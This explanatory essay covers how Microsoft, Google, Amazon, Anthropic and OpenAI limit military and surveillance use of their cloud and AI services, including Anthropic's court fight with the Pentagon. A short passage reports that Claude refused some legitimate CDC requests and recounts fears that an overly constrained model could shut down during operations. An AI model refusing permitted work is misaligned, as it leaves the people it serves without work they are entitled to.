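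On 25 September 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He explained that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company kept selling Israel other services, including cybersecurity.

Israel is not known to have punished Microsoft. An Israeli official told reporters the decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The limit therefore seems to have done Microsoft little harm, but it may also have had little effect on the unit. There is no sign that anyone deleted the recordings.

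### Complaints to European regulators

The Israeli news site ynet reported that in June 2026 Microsoft announced tougher human rights checks on its contracts with security bodies worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns (אדלסון, 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*). The channels could matter more than the checks, since journalists had found what Microsoft's first review missed.

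Microsoft still faced legal risk after it cut off the unit. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate the company's handling of the data. Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that the customer had chosen to move it in August. A year later two advocacy groups filed a privacy complaint in the Netherlands. They say a whistleblower's evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The 2025 cut-off may not have covered app data, which is different from intercepted phone calls.

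European regulators can enforce the law against Microsoft much more easily than against Clearview, because Microsoft has data centres, staff and money in the EU. The GDPR also covers a company's European operations wherever the people in the data live. Microsoft would probably argue that it was only a "processor", a company that handles data on a customer's instructions. A processor has fewer duties than the customer that decides why to collect the data. If a regulator accepted that defence, most of the responsibility would fall on the Israeli military, which no Dutch official can realistically fine. But a processor still has some duties, such as telling the customer if it thinks an instruction breaks the law.

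### Project Nimbus and the right to stop

Google and Amazon would have found it harder to restrict Israel's military as Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. In October 2025 the Guardian and its two partners, citing leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, reported that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their ordinary terms of service. The companies would owe penalties if they did so. Israeli officials wanted this protection because they expected employees, shareholders and campaigners to press the companies to withdraw.

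Under another reported term, if a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must send Israel a payment that matches the dialling code of the court's country. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1), and 3,900 would mean Italy (+39). Both companies denied that they would evade their legal obligations. Google has also maintained that Nimbus is not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check the leaks or the denials against it.

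A vendor bound by such terms can truthfully tell protesters that it has no power to stop a customer's abuse, but it gave up that power voluntarily to win the business. Microsoft also bid for Nimbus and lost in 2021, reportedly in part because it rejected some of Israel's demands. If that report is right, keeping its freedom to refuse contributed to the loss, four years before Microsoft used that freedom.

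### Two restrictions on Claude

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes the language model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down, relying mostly on undisputed facts.

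Anthropic gave its military customers more freedom than ordinary users, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software attacks people without a human decision.

Both companies' restrictions existed only in their contracts. Microsoft could at least check its billing records and disable a service. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter the model or switch it off once the military had installed it, so it had to trust the military to keep the agreement.

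In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

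At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would treat it as a danger to national security, declaring it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from government business. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat the company as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

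### The price of refusing

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, although the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. One dates from 2010, when Congress worried that an "adversary" might sabotage military computer systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

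More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. A court order in March limited the immediate damage, so the estimate reflects feared rather than actual losses.

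Refusing a military customer was far riskier for Anthropic than for Microsoft. Part of the difference comes from who the customer was, though politics and personalities may also have contributed. Israel was a foreign buyer with little power over Microsoft's other business. The Pentagon belongs to the government that regulates Anthropic, buys software for dozens of other agencies and can pressure thousands of contractors. A vendor's own government can do it more harm than any other customer can, though it can also offer the most protection.

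### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law did not fit the facts and gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company.

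Lin relied heavily on the timing. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the Pentagon's justification, a four-page memorandum, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

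The government's account of the danger also changed. At first Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that the company could not do this, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and making military operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the military's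 control over its technology during a war than to one company's finances.

At the May hearing, Katsas had suggested that the case did not depend on the government's angry rhetoric or on a remote off switch, because the model was unpredictable anyway. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that distrusts a model can simply decline to buy it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who criticised Hegseth's decision at that hearing, later dissented.

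The majority's concern has a technical basis. A model's training affects what it will refuse to do, so a supplier's values can affect the product even when the contract doesn't address them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but soldiers in combat could not wait for a fix. Even if the military had refused to buy Claude directly, that would not have kept other contractors from using it in systems they build for the military.

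But these points apply to every AI supplier. The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't fully inspect. Only the government's distrust set Anthropic apart, and it appears in the record only after the argument over restrictions had become public. The Pentagon had previously given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both restrictions were in force. Lin's explanation therefore fits the evidence better, although courts usually defer to the government on military risk, and the Washington judges were applying a different statute.

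The Washington case was still open in mid-November 2026. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. At the main stage of the case, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's fifteen included one from former heads of the armed services and one from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of the military purchases that the second statute covers, but do not let it extend the ban to the rest of the government or to contractors' unrelated work.

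### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified military work. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use them for "all lawful purposes" and published extracts from the contract. It says the agreement rules out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions.

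The clause on weapons is narrower than that description. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. The published clause cites the directive's January 2023 version, which supports OpenAI's reading.

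Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's original surveillance terms might let the Pentagon use the company's models to analyse personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March. The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and accepts that this covers tracking them with purchased data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the models without a further change to the contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

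The word "intentionally" still leaves open whether an analyst who collects thousands of Americans' messages while investigating a foreigner can then search them. The public text also does not show who checks for violations or what happens after one. OpenAI says it runs the models on its own cloud, keeps control of its safety systems and has security-cleared staff involved. If so, it can see more than Anthropic could. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater". As a competitor who had just lost the business, Amodei is not a neutral judge, but outsiders cannot test either account.

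Anthropic and OpenAI named the same two dangers, but Anthropic wanted its restrictions to apply even where the law allowed the use, while OpenAI tied its limits mainly to existing law and policy. OpenAI's amended clause on purchased data may nevertheless go beyond the law, because American law does not clearly forbid such purchases. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of limit it had told Anthropic it could not accept. But the clause also contains the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", so government lawyers could argue that it adds nothing to existing law.

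### What "any lawful purpose" does to responsibility

Under a contract that bans a particular use, the vendor can object when it learns of a violation, and it may be able to end the contract. With an "any lawful purpose" clause, the vendor has grounds to object only if the use is illegal. The customer's own lawyers are the first to decide whether it is legal, often in secret. If the public later discovers the use, the vendor can say it had no say in it, and the customer can say it was lawful. Outsiders usually can't read the contract or the legal advice.

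The history of phone surveillance shows how long the government and a secret court can decide what is lawful without public scrutiny. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk from telephone companies. The government believed that a statute allowed this, and a court that sat in secret agreed. The public learned of the programme only about seven years later, in 2013, from documents Edward Snowden leaked. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised it.

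The clause gives a vendor less protection in an injury lawsuit. The *Yearsley* defence covers only what the government authorised and directed, and permission to use a product in any lawful way is not an instruction to its maker.

Use restrictions can also protect the vendor, and Amazon has cited its own in the St. Louis wrongful-arrest case. A restriction that nobody monitors may do more to shift blame onto the customer than to prevent harm. Anthropic's two restrictions were open to that criticism, because the company could not detect violations. But Anthropic kept them when the Pentagon threatened billions of dollars of its revenue, which a company that wanted only a disclaimer probably would not have done.

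### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon holds that an elected government should decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Unlike a president, Amodei can't be removed by voters. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the Pentagon should call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. If that happened, the officers' objections are understandable. The government's lawyer warned in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", which would make long-term planning difficult.

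This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon choose a different supplier, but a weaker one for punishing a company that declines to sell on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei had agreed in writing that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. When a supplier declines a contract, the government can still find another supplier or build the tool itself. This would be different if only one company could provide something essential, but Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

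The main reply to the Pentagon is that "lawful" covers more than most people assume. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought Americans' phone location data from brokers and did not believe it needed a warrant. Both kinds of data can reveal where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

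AI makes that gap more important because it removes a practical limit. Suppose an agency buys the movements of a million people and an analyst needs ten minutes to work out each person's habits. The job would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work, so nobody would attempt it, and Congress had little reason to forbid it. Many copies of a language model could finish the job in days.

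Legislators could close the gap, and their decision would have a legitimacy that a company's terms of service lack. Until they do, the only limits beyond present law are those that vendors set. These limits are fragile because a company can drop them under pressure, as Anthropic dropped most of its own, and the customer can replace the company within hours.

Vendors' restrictions also protect only the people the vendor chooses to cover. American law gives foreigners abroad little protection from surveillance. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Anthropic's restriction on surveillance applied only to Americans, and its military terms expressly allowed work on foreign intelligence. OpenAI's restriction covers "U.S. persons and nationals". Neither would have applied to the Palestinians whose calls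 Unit 8200 recorded. Microsoft's rule did, because it refers to civilians without mentioning their nationality.
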